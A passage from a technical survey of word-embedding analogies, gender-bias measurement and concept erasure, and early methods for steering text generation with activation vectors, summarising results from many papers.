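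The pair search involves fewer choices, but its settings affect the answer. Given *man*, *doctor* and *woman* and a distance limit of 1, it returns *nurse* with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, *midwife* with 50,000 and *gynecologist* with 100,000. With 50,000 words, lowering the limit to 0.8 changes the answer to *doctors*, and raising it to 1.2 changes it to *woman*.

Researchers can also choose which of the ranked answers to report. Nissim and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Thomas Manzini and colleagues on racial and religious bias, which went through three versions. In the first, Manzini and colleagues accidentally ran their question backwards. They reported "*black* is to *criminal* as *caucasian* is to *police*", but the program had found "*caucasian* is to *criminal* as *black* is to *police*". The second version corrected the error, but three of its six analogies used a word from lower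 in the top ten instead of the top answer. In the third, *warzone* appeared as the answer for *christian*, *familial* and *muslim*. When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce this with the additive rule, *warzone* came 7,172nd on average. Some of the mismatch may come from a difference in rules, because the paper did not make clear which one it had used. Nissim and colleagues ask that anyone who reports the tenth answer also report the nine above it.

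They still accept that embeddings "do encode human biases" and object only to using analogies to measure them.

A simple change to the question gives a better measure. For vectors of length 1, a candidate x scores x · *doctor* − x · *man* + x · *woman*. Swapping *man* and *woman* and subtracting the new score from the old leaves

2 x · (*woman* − *man*)

Without *doctor*, b no longer has an advantage, and only the position of x along the gender offset remains. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured this position for occupations, using *she* − *he*, and found a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is. The positions in word2vec and GloVe vectors had a correlation of 0.81. These figures don't depend on barred answers or a hand-picked example, and they support the claim of bias better than the analogy in the paper's title does.

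### Projecting out a gender direction

The repair builds on the same measure. Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten differences such as *she* − *he* and *woman* − *man* and used PCA to find the one direction that best captures them. Call it g, with length 1. They then replaced the vector w of every word that should be neutral by

w' = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

The number w · g is the word's position along g. The formula subtracts the vector's component along g, an operation called projection, and rescales the rest to length 1. Words that are gendered by definition, such as *brother*, keep their gender component. The researchers selected 218 such words from the vocabulary with the help of dictionary definitions.

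A second step gives gendered pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather* the vectors n + s·g and n − s·g, where n is the pair's average without its component along g, and s is chosen to make each vector's length 1. A neutral word such as *babysit* has no component along g, so it is now equally similar to both words in the pair.

The main bias measure is the average of |cos(w, g)| over neutral words. It was 0.08 for 327 occupations before the repair, which makes it 0 by construction. The share of the top 150 pairs that were stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%, and the answer to "*he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to what?" changed from *nurse* to *physician*. Scores on two word-similarity tests and one analogy test changed by less than half a point, so the repair did little damage.

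The fall in stereotyped pairs provides little independent confirmation because it follows largely from the formulas. After the second step is applied to *she* and *he*, their difference points exactly along g. The difference between any two neutral words is at right angles to g, so the pair search scores them 0. *Sewing*–*carpentry* therefore cannot reappear, even if the rest of the vectors still separates typically female activities from typically male ones. *Physician* is also an expected answer, because the offset now adds nothing to a neutral candidate's score and the best neutral answer is simply the permitted word nearest to *doctor*.

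Bolukbasi and colleagues cited Ben Schmidt, who had described the bias in a 2015 blog post and proposed removing several gender dimensions, one for each word pair. They called his approach similar but simpler. They compared their repaired vectors only with the originals, so the paper doesn't show which method removes more bias.

### Gender in the repaired vectors

A stereotype can survive the projection. Suppose each word vector has two numbers, and the first is its position along g. *Nurse* is at (0.6, 0.8), *receptionist* at (0.8, 0.6) and *captain* at (−0.8, −0.6). After projection and rescaling to length 1, *nurse* and *receptionist* are both at (0, 1) and *captain* is at (0, −1). All three score 0 on the bias measure, but the second number still separates *nurse* and *receptionist* from *captain*.

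In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether this happens in real vectors. They left out words gendered by definition and labelled the rest male or female by their original position along *he* − *she*. They took the 5,000 most biased words, half male and half female, trained a classifier that can use curved boundaries on 1,000 of them, and tested it on the other 4,000. In a second test, they sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters without using the labels, then checked how well the clusters matched the genders. Guessing would score about 50% on either test.

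They also examined a method by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, who trained new GloVe vectors so that most gender information would be in each vector's last number, which users could then drop.

| Vectors | Classifier, before | Classifier, after | Clusters, before | Clusters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, direction projected out | 98.25% | 88.88% | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| GloVe, trained to be gender-neutral | 98.65% | 96.53% | 100% | 85.6% |

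Gonen and Goldberg explain that most pairs of words keep their old similarity after the projection. *Nurse* is no longer closer to *woman* than to *man*, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. The correlation between a profession's original bias and the number of male-leaning words among its nearest neighbours fell only from 0.747 to 0.606.

Bolukbasi and colleagues foresaw the problem. They called such associations indirect bias and acknowledged that it was hard to evaluate without knowing how much of a similarity is due to gender. But their measure compares the similarity of two words before and after removing g, so it too is automatically 0 for repaired vectors.

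Gonen and Goldberg took their labels from *he* − *she*, while the repair removed g, a blend of ten differences, so some of *he* − *she* may have survived and helped the classifier. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) later removed all ten differences from GloVe vectors, including *she* − *he*, and a linear classifier still recovered the labels with 80.7% accuracy.

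A more serious objection is that the classifier may recognize topics such as sport or fashion, which are part of what the words mean. That is a good reason not to remove everything that correlates with gender, but it doesn't show that the gender information is gone. A program that screens résumés could use the same topics as a substitute for gender, which is the kind of harm Gonen and Goldberg had in mind. They conclude that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it. Of the three claims about directions, the reading claim holds for g and the identity claim fails.

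### What can show that a concept is gone

The argument applies to any direction v of length 1, in word vectors or in a language model's activations. Subtracting (h · v)v from a vector h leaves a position along v of

(h − (h · v)v) · v = h · v − h · v = 0

This holds whatever v stands for, even if v is random. A score computed along the removed direction therefore shows only that the subtraction was done correctly. To find out whether the concept is gone, one has to look for it in the vectors left after the subtraction, for example by training a new classifier on them.

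Ravfogel and colleagues turned this test into a method. They train a linear classifier to recognize gender, project out the direction it uses, train another on the result, and repeat. Removing ten directions learned this way lowered linear accuracy to 54.4%, while removing the ten hand-picked ones left it at 80.7%. After 35 rounds, it was 49.3%. A curved-boundary classifier of the kind Gonen and Goldberg used also did no better than chance, but a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. When a newly trained classifier fails, it therefore shows only that the concept is hidden from classifiers of that type.

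The number of rounds matters less than the choice of direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single well-chosen projection protects about as well against linear classifiers as 35 rounds do, and disturbs the neighbours of other words less. *LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated training with an exact formula. For a concept with two values and known labels, it reduces to

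x' = x − (z − p)(m₁ − m₀)

where z is 1 if the example has the property and 0 if not, p is the share of examples that have it, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of the two groups. Afterwards both groups have the same average. The vector m₁ − m₀ is the same difference of averages that researchers use for steering, and *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering a model to delete a concept is a special case of this kind of erasure when the activations have been standardized.

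Groups with the same average can still differ, for instance in their spread, and a neural network can use that difference to tell them apart. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) lowered neural classifiers' accuracy on male and female words in GloVe to 51.8%, but they had to reduce the vectors to 125 dimensions, and the correlation between the vectors' word similarities and human judgements fell from 0.70 to 0.64. According to Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, linear methods still offer guarantees only against linear classifiers, while earlier nonlinear methods remove more in practice but offer no guarantees. They prove that their own method also hides the concept from nonlinear classifiers if, among other assumptions, it reconstructs the vectors perfectly and achieves independence from the concept across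 the whole population.

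## Testing word vectors against shuffled pairs

The flaws in the analogy test leave open whether word vectors lack regular offsets or have some that the test measures badly. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, point out that critics of the test often left unclear which they meant. To find out which is true, they split the standard score into its parts and then compared true word pairs with shuffled ones, using the 40 relations of BATS and the word2vec vectors trained on Google News.

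### The parts of the analogy score

Write o_a for the offset a∗ − a and o_b for b∗ − b. The standard score of the right answer is the cosine between b + o_a and b∗. Leaving aside the division by the vectors' lengths, this is

(b + o_a) · b∗ = b · b∗ + o_a · o_b + o_a · b

In the question "*France* is to *Paris* as *China* is to what?", the term b · b∗ measures how close *China* and *Beijing* are. The term o_a · o_b measures how well the two offsets agree, which is what the test is meant to assess. The remaining term, o_a · b, doesn't involve *Beijing*, so it doesn't affect whether *Beijing* scores higher than another word.

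Fournier and colleagues averaged each term over all the questions in a relation. The agreement between offsets was positive in every relation, but almost always smaller than the closeness of b and b∗. The standard score therefore depends mostly on how near a word is to b. Linzen had concluded the same from accuracy figures, as had Rogers and colleagues.

If b is allowed as an answer, b∗ scores higher than b only when o_a · o_b is larger than 1 − cos(b, b∗), as derived earlier for vectors of length 1. Fournier and colleagues measured both quantities and found that o_a · o_b was on average too small to meet this condition.

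Rogers and colleagues and Schluter had suggested that the offsets may be too short to carry the sum away from b. Fournier and colleagues disagree, for two reasons. Offsets within a relation have similar lengths, so if *Beijing* − *China* is long enough to reach from *China* to *Beijing*, then *Paris* − *France* should be long enough to do so too. The offsets are also about as long as the word vectors themselves. For example, two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 are exactly 1 apart. On this account, the sum lands far from b but in a region with no words, and b is the nearest word only because all the others are even further away. The argument concerns averages, so a single question can still fail because its offset is too short, as in the made-up example of *king* and *queen*.

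### Parallel offsets from two clusters

Levy and Goldberg had already found that the right answer is seldom the word whose offset best matches the direction of the first offset. But an offset similarity of 0.2, say, might still be much higher than unrelated words would produce. Judging how poor the match is therefore requires a baseline, which should be higher than zero.

A gap between two groups of words can line up the offsets in the vectors themselves, just as it does in two-dimensional plots. Four made-up vectors show how:

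- *France* = (0, 0)
- *China* = (0, 2)
- *Paris* = (10, 2)
- *Beijing* = (10, 0)

The offsets from country to capital are (10, 2) and (10, −2), and their cosine is 0.92. This is not strong evidence for a "capital of" direction, because the offsets of the wrong pairs, *France* to *Beijing* and *China* to *Paris*, are both (10, 0) and have a cosine of 1. If the capitals move closer to the countries, to (1, 2) and (1, 0), the cosine of the true offsets drops to −0.6, although the two countries are still the same distance apart, and so are the two capitals.

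Let D be the average capital vector minus the average country vector. The offset from any country to any capital is D plus a remainder that depends on the two words. All the offsets therefore share D however the words are paired, and D makes up a larger part of them when the two groups are farther apart.

The average of all the offsets is exactly D however the words are paired, so it carries no information about which capital belongs to which country. If adding D to *France* leads to *Paris*, that is because *Paris* has roughly the same place among the capitals as *France* has among the countries. For the same reason, shuffling the pairs doesn't change a steering vector averaged over paired texts, so a control for steering has to scramble the labels instead.

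### Offset concentration and pairing consistency

Fournier and colleagues propose one measure for the similarity of the offsets and another for the pairing. For a relation with N word pairs, let u_i be the offset of pair i, rescaled to length 1. The offset concentration score (OCS) is the average cosine between the offsets of different pairs:

OCS = (1 / (N(N − 1))) Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} u_i · u_j

It is 1 if all the offsets are parallel, and close to 0 if they share no direction.

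The pairing consistency score (PCS) uses a shuffled-pair control. The program keeps the start words, such as *France* and *China*, and reassigns the end words at random, so that *France* may get *Beijing* but never *Paris*. It then computes the cosine between every two true offsets and between every two shuffled offsets. With 50 pairs, each set has 1,225 cosines.

To compare the two collections, Fournier and colleagues use the area under the curve (AUC). The curve shows, for every possible threshold, what share of the true cosines and what share of the shuffled cosines lie above it. The area under it equals the chance that a true cosine picked at random is higher than a shuffled one picked at random. The score averages this over 50 shuffled sets:

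PCS = (1/50) Σ_s AUC(true cosines, cosines of shuffled set s)

A PCS of 1 means every true cosine is higher than every shuffled one, and 0.5 means the pairing makes no difference. In the made-up example above, the OCS is 0.92 but the PCS is 0.

They also ran both measures on sets of word pairs built to contain no relation. For some sets, they shuffled the pairings within one relation. For others, they combined start words from one relation with end words from another, such as singular nouns with past tenses, or replaced one side with random words.

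| Measure | Word pairs | Inflections | Derivations | World facts | Dictionary relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | true pairs | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |
| PCS | all baselines | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| OCS | true pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| OCS | shuffled within the relation | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| OCS | mismatched relations, same type | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
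| OCS | mismatched relations, different types | 0.175 | 0.173 | 0.223 | 0.134 |
| OCS | random start words | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.204 | 0.069 |
| OCS | random end words | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.137 | 0.059 |

For facts about the world, such as countries and their capitals, 86% of the offset concentration remains after shuffling. In every column except inflections, mismatched relations produce more parallel offsets than the true pairs do. Fournier and colleagues suggest that mismatched groups lie further apart, which would narrow the angles between offsets. In the rows with random words, one coherent group is enough to give a positive score, and the OCS falls to 0.000 only when both sides are random. Parallel offsets alone are therefore not evidence that the vectors encode a relation.

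Pairing consistency passes this check because it stays at 0.50 for every baseline. By this measure, word2vec clearly encodes inflections such as plurals. A true cosine is higher than a shuffled one in about 85% of comparisons for inflections, 68% for derivations, 56% for world facts and 54% for dictionary relations. The last two are only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Each figure is an average over ten relations, and individual relations may score higher or lower.

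The offsets are also far from parallel in absolute terms. The average cosine for inflections is 0.295, which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. If the offsets have equal length, the angle must be below 60 degrees for the right word to beat b. PCS can therefore be high even when the sum almost never lands on the right word.

The PCS still depends partly on how close the paired words are. *Student* and *students* differ mainly in number, while the shuffled pair *student* and *cats* also differs in topic, which makes shuffled offsets less parallel. Fournier and colleagues acknowledge that relations with closer pairs also have higher PCS. They consider this partly legitimate, because two words that differ in only one respect ought to be close. Nearness alone would not produce a high PCS. If each plural lay near its singular but in an unrelated direction, the true offsets would be roughly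 at right angles to one another, and so would most of the shuffled ones.

Their appendix contains a warning about a different way of reporting the result. Instead of comparing offsets with one another, a researcher might compare each offset with the average direction of all of them. For N pairs, the mean cosine is then

√(1/N + ((N − 1)/N) × OCS)

With 50 pairs and an OCS of 0.198, this gives 0.46. Offsets with no common direction would still score 0.14, because each offset is part of the average it is compared with. A shuffled relation with an OCS of 0.170 would score 0.43, so the larger numbers make the evidence look stronger but don't separate true pairs from shuffled ones any better.

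### How the control changes the ranking of vectors

Fournier and colleagues repeated the comparison with five other sets of vectors. Dict2vec also learns from dictionary definitions, and Numberbatch also uses ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge. They took only the fixed token vectors, not the activations, from the language models BERT and GPT-2.

| Vectors | Accuracy on inflections, input words barred | Accuracy on inflections, input words allowed | PCS, inflections | PCS, derivations | PCS, world facts |
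|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.6% | 9.9% | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 |
| GloVe | 64.5% | 22.4% | 0.860 | 0.710 | 0.623 |
| dict2vec | 50.3% | 0.1% | 0.700 | 0.630 | 0.628 |
| Numberbatch | 36.0% | 22.6% | 0.924 | 0.805 | 0.674 |
| BERT | 56.8% | 1.8% | 0.821 | 0.632 | 0.569 |
| GPT-2 | 11.9% | 1.9% | 0.651 | 0.732 | 0.513 |

Numberbatch comes fifth of six on the standard test of inflections but has the highest pairing consistency score (PCS) in every column. A researcher who relied on the standard test would have rejected the vectors with the most regular pairs, although some of that regularity may come from the database rather than text. Word2vec also scores higher on world facts (19.8%) than on derivations (15.8%) in the standard test, but its PCS is higher for derivations. Fournier and colleagues think the wide gap between groups such as countries and capitals probably inflates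 the accuracy on facts.

The word2vec figures also show that a low score on the test doesn't rule out the claim. With the input words allowed as answers, the sum gives the right inflection in only one case in ten, yet the same inflections have a PCS of 0.851.

### Why offsets might be regular

Word2vec learns only which words occur near which, so the regularity needs an explanation. Most theories start from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word x and a neighbour c occur together than chance would predict:

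PMI(x, c) = log [p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c))] = log [p(c | x) / p(c)]

Word2vec gives every word two vectors, one as a word and one as a neighbour, or context, of other words. Levy and Goldberg showed in another 2014 paper that training moves the dot product of x's word vector and c's context vector towards PMI(x, c) minus a constant. A word's vector is then a compressed list of its PMI values with every possible neighbour.

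Subtracting two such lists cancels p(c):

PMI(*queen*, c) − PMI(*king*, c) = log [p(c | *queen*) / p(c | *king*)]

Two offsets are equal if these ratios agree for every neighbour c. For example, if *her* is five times as likely near *queen* as near *king*, it must also be five times as likely near *woman* as near *man*. The GloVe paper conjectured this, and *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proved it for word2vec vectors that reproduce the PMI values exactly. The proof does not explain why the ratios should agree in real text. Two earlier theories relied on assumptions that don't hold in practice. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues (2016) assumed that word vectors spread evenly in all directions, and Alex Gittens and colleagues (2017) assumed that all words are equally frequent.

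Ethayarajh and colleagues look at the pairs themselves. Their main quantity is the co-occurrence shifted PMI:

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

Under their assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors falls linearly as csPMI rises, so pairs with equal csPMI are equally far apart. They use this to state when four words form a parallelogram. For example, *king*–*queen* must have the same csPMI as *man*–*woman*, *king*–*man* must have the same csPMI as *queen*–*woman*, and all four vectors must lie in one plane. These strong assumptions require the vectors to reproduce the PMI values without error, every word to be equally likely to recur near itself, and the context vectors to be a scaled copy of the word vectors. A revised version of the paper makes some of these assumptions explicit.

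The evidence comes from the 14 relations of the Google set. Accuracy was higher where csPMI varied less from pair to pair (correlation −0.70). Capitals of well-known countries had a csPMI variance of 0.345 and an accuracy of 95.4%, while currencies had a variance of 4.008 and an accuracy of 9.2%. But a country and its capital occurred together a median of 3,436.5 times in Wikipedia, and a country and its currency only 19 times, so scarce data could account for both the high variance and the low accuracy for currencies. Accuracy on these questions also depends on how near b∗ is to b. The relationship between csPMI and distance should be exact in theory, but the correlation was only 0.50 for randomly chosen words.

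Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, objected to the preprint of that theory that equal opposite sides do not make a parallelogram in more than two dimensions. They also argue that word and context vectors cannot be equal for ordinary text, and the argument applies to scaled copies as well. Their own theory rests on paraphrase. Two sets of words paraphrase each other if the same neighbours are likely around both. Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, gives a short derivation of the step from sets to sums:

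PMI({a, b}, c) = PMI(a, c) + PMI(b, c) + Δ_c

Here {a, b} stands for a and b occurring together, and Δ_c is zero if the two words occur independently of each other, both in general and near c. Suppose that {*king*, *woman*} and {*queen*, *man*} paraphrase each other. The left-hand sides are then nearly equal, and if the two Δ terms are also similar,

PMI(*queen*, c) ≈ PMI(*king*, c) − PMI(*man*, c) + PMI(*woman*, c)

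for every c. The relation carries over to word vectors if the compression of PMI lists into vectors roughly preserves sums. The theory doesn't need uniform word frequencies or matching context vectors, and it names the sources of error. It does need the words in each set to occur together often enough to have measurable probabilities.

Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, tested this on *text8*, a sample of 100 million characters from Wikipedia. Only 16% of the word sets that the theory needs for BATS, such as {*king*, *woman*}, occurred together within five words, yet vectors trained on the same text with the same window did about as well on analogies as usual. For the rest, they ranked 100 million possible word sets by how well each paraphrased the first set. In 29 of 30 relations, the average rank of the set that should have matched was worse than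 one million. Because most counts in such a small sample are zero, Fournier and Dunbar had to replace the zeros with a tiny number before taking logarithms, so the ranks partly reflect missing data. But the vectors learned from the same sparse data, so it is hard to see how good paraphrases could have produced their success.

A more recent theory avoids the need for particular words to occur together. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) describe each word by a list of d yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not. Their central assumption is that each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently of the others. The PMI of two words is then a sum with one term for each attribute:

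PMI(i, j) = Σ_k f_k(attribute k of i, attribute k of j)

*Queen* and *king* differ only in gender, so subtracting their PMI values cancels every term except the one for gender. The same term remains for *woman* and *man*, so the two offsets are exactly equal. Vectors with about as many dimensions as there are attributes are enough to preserve this equality. Without the logarithm, the effects multiply instead of adding, and good analogies require much more restrictive conditions. This fits the observation that vectors built from PMI do better than those built from raw ratios.

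In a simulation with 12 attributes, analogies still worked very well when Korchinski and colleagues kept only 15% of the possible words and added noise. The theory also explains a puzzling finding from 2020, that analogies persist after researchers delete every direct co-occurrence of words such as *king* and *queen*. With eight attributes there are 256 words and 65,536 co-occurrence values, of which only 256 belong to pairs that differ in gender alone. The gender direction comes mainly from how each word occurs with all the others. When Korchinski and colleagues made the same kind of deletion in Wikipedia data, accuracy hardly fell. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that a pair's own csPMI causes the regularity, although the csPMI theorem applies only to exact vectors, not compressed ones.

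The model's result depends mainly on the independence assumption, which makes the ratios agree by construction. Korchinski and colleagues call the model a great simplification and mention words with several senses, such as *bank*, and attributes that form hierarchies. The low pairing consistency of dictionary relations suggests that many relations don't behave like a single independent attribute.

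The papers presenting these theories vary in how much they address criticism of the test. Allen and Hospedales cite Linzen, but they state in a figure caption that *queen* is the closest vector to the sum, without mentioning the exclusion rule. Ethayarajh and colleagues mention the rule as part of the reason analogies work despite noise, but they do not cite Linzen, Rogers and colleagues, or Schluter. Korchinski and colleagues (2025) do not cite any of these three or Fournier and colleagues, and their reference list includes some wrong authors for both of the 2018–2019 theories.

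The omission matters because offsets are exactly parallel under ideal conditions in all three theories, while measured offsets are closer to right angles than to parallel. Fournier and Dunbar warn that a theory of why the test succeeds may explain properties of secondary interest. The regularity that needs explaining is weaker than the one claimed in 2013. Words in the same relation differ in somewhat similar directions, more so than mismatched words do. The shuffled-pair control supports this claim well for inflections, moderately for derivations and only faintly for facts and dictionary relations. The standard test could not have established it, because nearness and separate clusters also raise the score.

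## Steering text generation before 2023

Researchers had steered generative models with vectors for years before activation addition, starting with image models. A generative image model turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. In 2015 Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Soumith Chintala applied the arithmetic of word vectors to these codes. They took the code for a smiling woman, subtracted the code for a woman with a neutral expression, added the code for a man with a neutral expression, and got pictures of a smiling man. For each term they averaged the codes of three images, because single codes gave unstable results.

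In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) call smiles the most famous case, citing 2016 papers by Anders Larsen and colleagues and by Tom White. A smile direction is typically the mean code of smiling faces minus the mean code of faces that don't smile.

An image generator turns any sum of codes into a picture, so researchers don't have to search a vocabulary for the nearest word or decide which words to exclude. If the offset is too short, anyone can see that the picture barely changes. The same is true of models that turn a vector into a sentence.

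### One unit for sentiment

The simplest intervention on a text model changes a single number. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) at OpenAI trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network carries 4,096 numbers, called units, from one step to the next. Classifiers trained to predict sentiment from these units relied mostly on one of them. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units.

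To steer the network, they fixed the unit at +1 or −1 at every step. Fixing unit k at the value s amounts to adding a vector to the state h:

h' = h + (s − h_k) e_k

Here e_k has a 1 in position k and 0 everywhere else. The push is always in the same direction, but its size depends on the unit's current value.

There is good evidence here for the reading claim but very little for the steering claim. Radford and colleagues printed ten random samples, five for each setting, with no score and no unsteered samples for comparison. The training data contained more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews, so the network would presumably have written mostly positive reviews without steering. The negative samples are more informative, but they are mixed, and one begins "Great little item". Radford and colleagues acknowledged this and suspected that the training data caused it.

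Training took about a month on four graphics processors, after which steering required almost no extra computation. But the method works only if the network happens to have a unit for the desired concept. The 2019 paper *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* reuses the method for sentiment, which already had a unit, and fixes that unit at +1 or −1 to control the tone of fake reviews.

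### Arithmetic on sentence codes

A text autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector z, and a decoder, which turns z back into a sentence. This vector is the equivalent of an image model's latent code. *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders* (2017) describes how to change a sentence's main verb by changing z. The researchers generated a million sentences and parsed them to find the verbs. To replace *sleeping* with *walking*, they subtracted the mean vector of the sentences with *sleeping* from z and added the mean vector of those with *walking*. They changed subjects and modifiers the same way.

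This works only if the vectors have some order, and Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019) showed in *Educating Text Autoencoders* that they may have none. They trained an ordinary autoencoder on 500 sequences of zeros and ones that formed five clusters. It reconstructed every sequence perfectly but mixed the clusters together in its latent space. They also proved that, if the encoder is flexible enough, training does not favor one assignment of sentences to vectors over another. To fix this, they deleted words at random from the input and trained the model to restore the original sentence. Two similar sentences can then become the same damaged sentence, so the encoder does better by placing them close together.

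Shen and colleagues presented their next experiment as a sentence-level version of *king* − *man* + *woman*. They encoded 100 past-tense and 100 present-tense sentences, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other to get a tense vector. Adding or subtracting this vector switched the tense of 50.3% of test sentences, according to a parser. In a human evaluation, the method succeeded on 74 of 200 sentences, which Shen and colleagues reported as 44.6% after excluding 34 sentences marked as not applicable.

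They built a sentiment vector v the same way, from 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews, and tested it at three strengths, measuring accuracy, BLEU and perplexity. Accuracy is the share of outputs that a classifier assigns to the desired sentiment. BLEU counts the runs of one to four words that a text shares with a reference text, here the original sentence, and is 100 if the two are identical. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the text, so a lower figure suggests more fluent writing.

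| Model | Strength | Accuracy | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | v | 7.2% | 86.0 | 33.7 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 1.5v | 25.1% | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 2v | 57.5% | 27.4 | 139.8 |
| With deleted words | v | 36.2% | 40.9 | 40.0 |
| With deleted words | 1.5v | 73.6% | 18.2 | 54.1 |
| With deleted words | 2v | 91.8% | 7.3 | 61.8 |
| Trained with sentiment labels | none | 81.7% | 12.4 | 38.4 |

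In the first row, the decoder usually returns the original sentence almost unchanged, much as *king* − *man* + *woman* usually leads back to *king*. This counts as a failure here, whereas the word analogy test excluded the input words as possible answers. At the last strength, accuracy is high, so anyone who saw only the accuracy column would choose this setting, but little of the original sentence remains. For example, a complaint about tasteless and slimy food becomes "the food is gigantic".

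Shen and colleagues reported all three measures at every strength, so readers can see the trade-off. The results support the steering claim for the improved autoencoder but not the identity claim, because the vector changes much more than sentiment. The method also requires training an autoencoder, here on 444,000 short sentences, and cannot steer an existing language model.

### Plug and Play Language Models

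In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) steered a 345-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 without changing its weights. The usual methods for controllable generation required training a new model or fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on data for one purpose). Their method adds only a small attribute model that scores how well a text fits the desired property.

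A transformer stores two vectors per layer for each earlier position in the text, a key and a value, and later positions read from them. Call this whole store H. Before choosing each new token, the program computes the gradient g, the direction in which a small change to H would raise the attribute's score fastest, and updates the shift ΔH:

ΔH ← ΔH + α g / |g|^γ

Here α sets the step size and γ controls how much the formula evens out differences in gradient length. The program repeats the update 3 to 10 times, reruns the model with H + ΔH and picks the next token. Without constraints, these updates soon produce nonsense that scores well. To prevent this, the update also penalizes departures from the original model's predictions, and the program blends the steered and original probabilities before sampling.

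For topics, the attribute model is a list of words, and the score is the logarithm of their combined probability as the next token. The seven topics were science, the military, law, computers, space, politics and religion. For sentiment, the attribute model is a one-layer classifier trained on film reviews. Dathathri and colleagues also tried classifiers for clickbait and toxic language.

Nine annotators compared pairs of texts in random order without knowing which method had produced them, and each pair received three votes. They also rated fluency from 1 to 5. The four variants separate the effect of changing the activations from the effect of generating several texts and keeping the one that the attribute model scores highest.

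| Variant | On topic | Fluency (topics) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one text | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Original model, best of several | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Changed activations, one text | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Changed activations, best of several | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, almost all the improvement comes from changing the activations. For sentiment, choosing among unsteered texts works slightly better than changing the activations for a single text, and produces much more fluent writing. Combining the two works far better than either alone. Without the second row, readers might have credited the activations with the whole rise from 19.3% to 73.7%.

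Dathathri and colleagues also compared the combined method with other systems. Weighted decoding, which raises the probability of suitable words, produced on-topic text in 35.7% of cases, against 47.8% for their method in the same comparison. CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained to follow control codes, scored lower than their method on topic (50.0% against 56.0%) but higher on sentiment (76.7% against 70.0%). The comparison with CTRL was uneven because CTRL supplied one text per opening phrase, while each steered text was the best of several.

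Steering worked less well for some topics than others, with the share of texts on topic ranging from 27% for the military to 69% for politics. Forcing a topic on an unlikely opening, such as a text about space that begins "The pizza", required doubling or tripling the steering strength. That text ends by citing "space listings on the space site space.space". Steering against toxicity cut the share of toxic texts from 63.6% to 4.6% for openings designed to provoke them. For three ordinary openings that name an ethnic or religious group, the rate fell for two and rose from 8% to 10% for the third.

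The method's gradient depends on the text so far, so the shift toward positive sentiment can point in a different direction at every token. The method therefore doesn't produce a reusable steering vector. Good results show that changes to activations can control a model, but they are not evidence for a fixed sentiment direction. Recomputing the shift also takes several backward passes through the model for every token, while a fixed vector needs only one addition.

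### A steering vector for every sentence

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, came closer to the later methods and already used the term "steering vector". They asked whether one vector, added inside a model with fixed weights, could make it write a particular sentence word for word. The model was the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. For a sentence x with tokens x₁ to x_T, they searched for

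z = argmax Σ_t log p(x_t | x₁ … x_{t−1}, z)

This is the vector that makes the sentence most probable. They started from a random z and improved it by gradient descent for up to 500 steps. To test it, they gave the model only z and a beginning-of-sentence marker, and took the most probable token at each step.

The test set contained 64 sentences each from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia. Here BLEU compares the output with the target sentence, so 100 means perfect recovery. Adding the vector after the attention step of layer 6 gave a score of 100.0 when it was added at every position and 99.8 when it was added only at the first. Adding it at the embedding layer gave 34.0, and adding it just before the output gave 6.7. The middle layers worked best, and researchers later found the same for steering in general.

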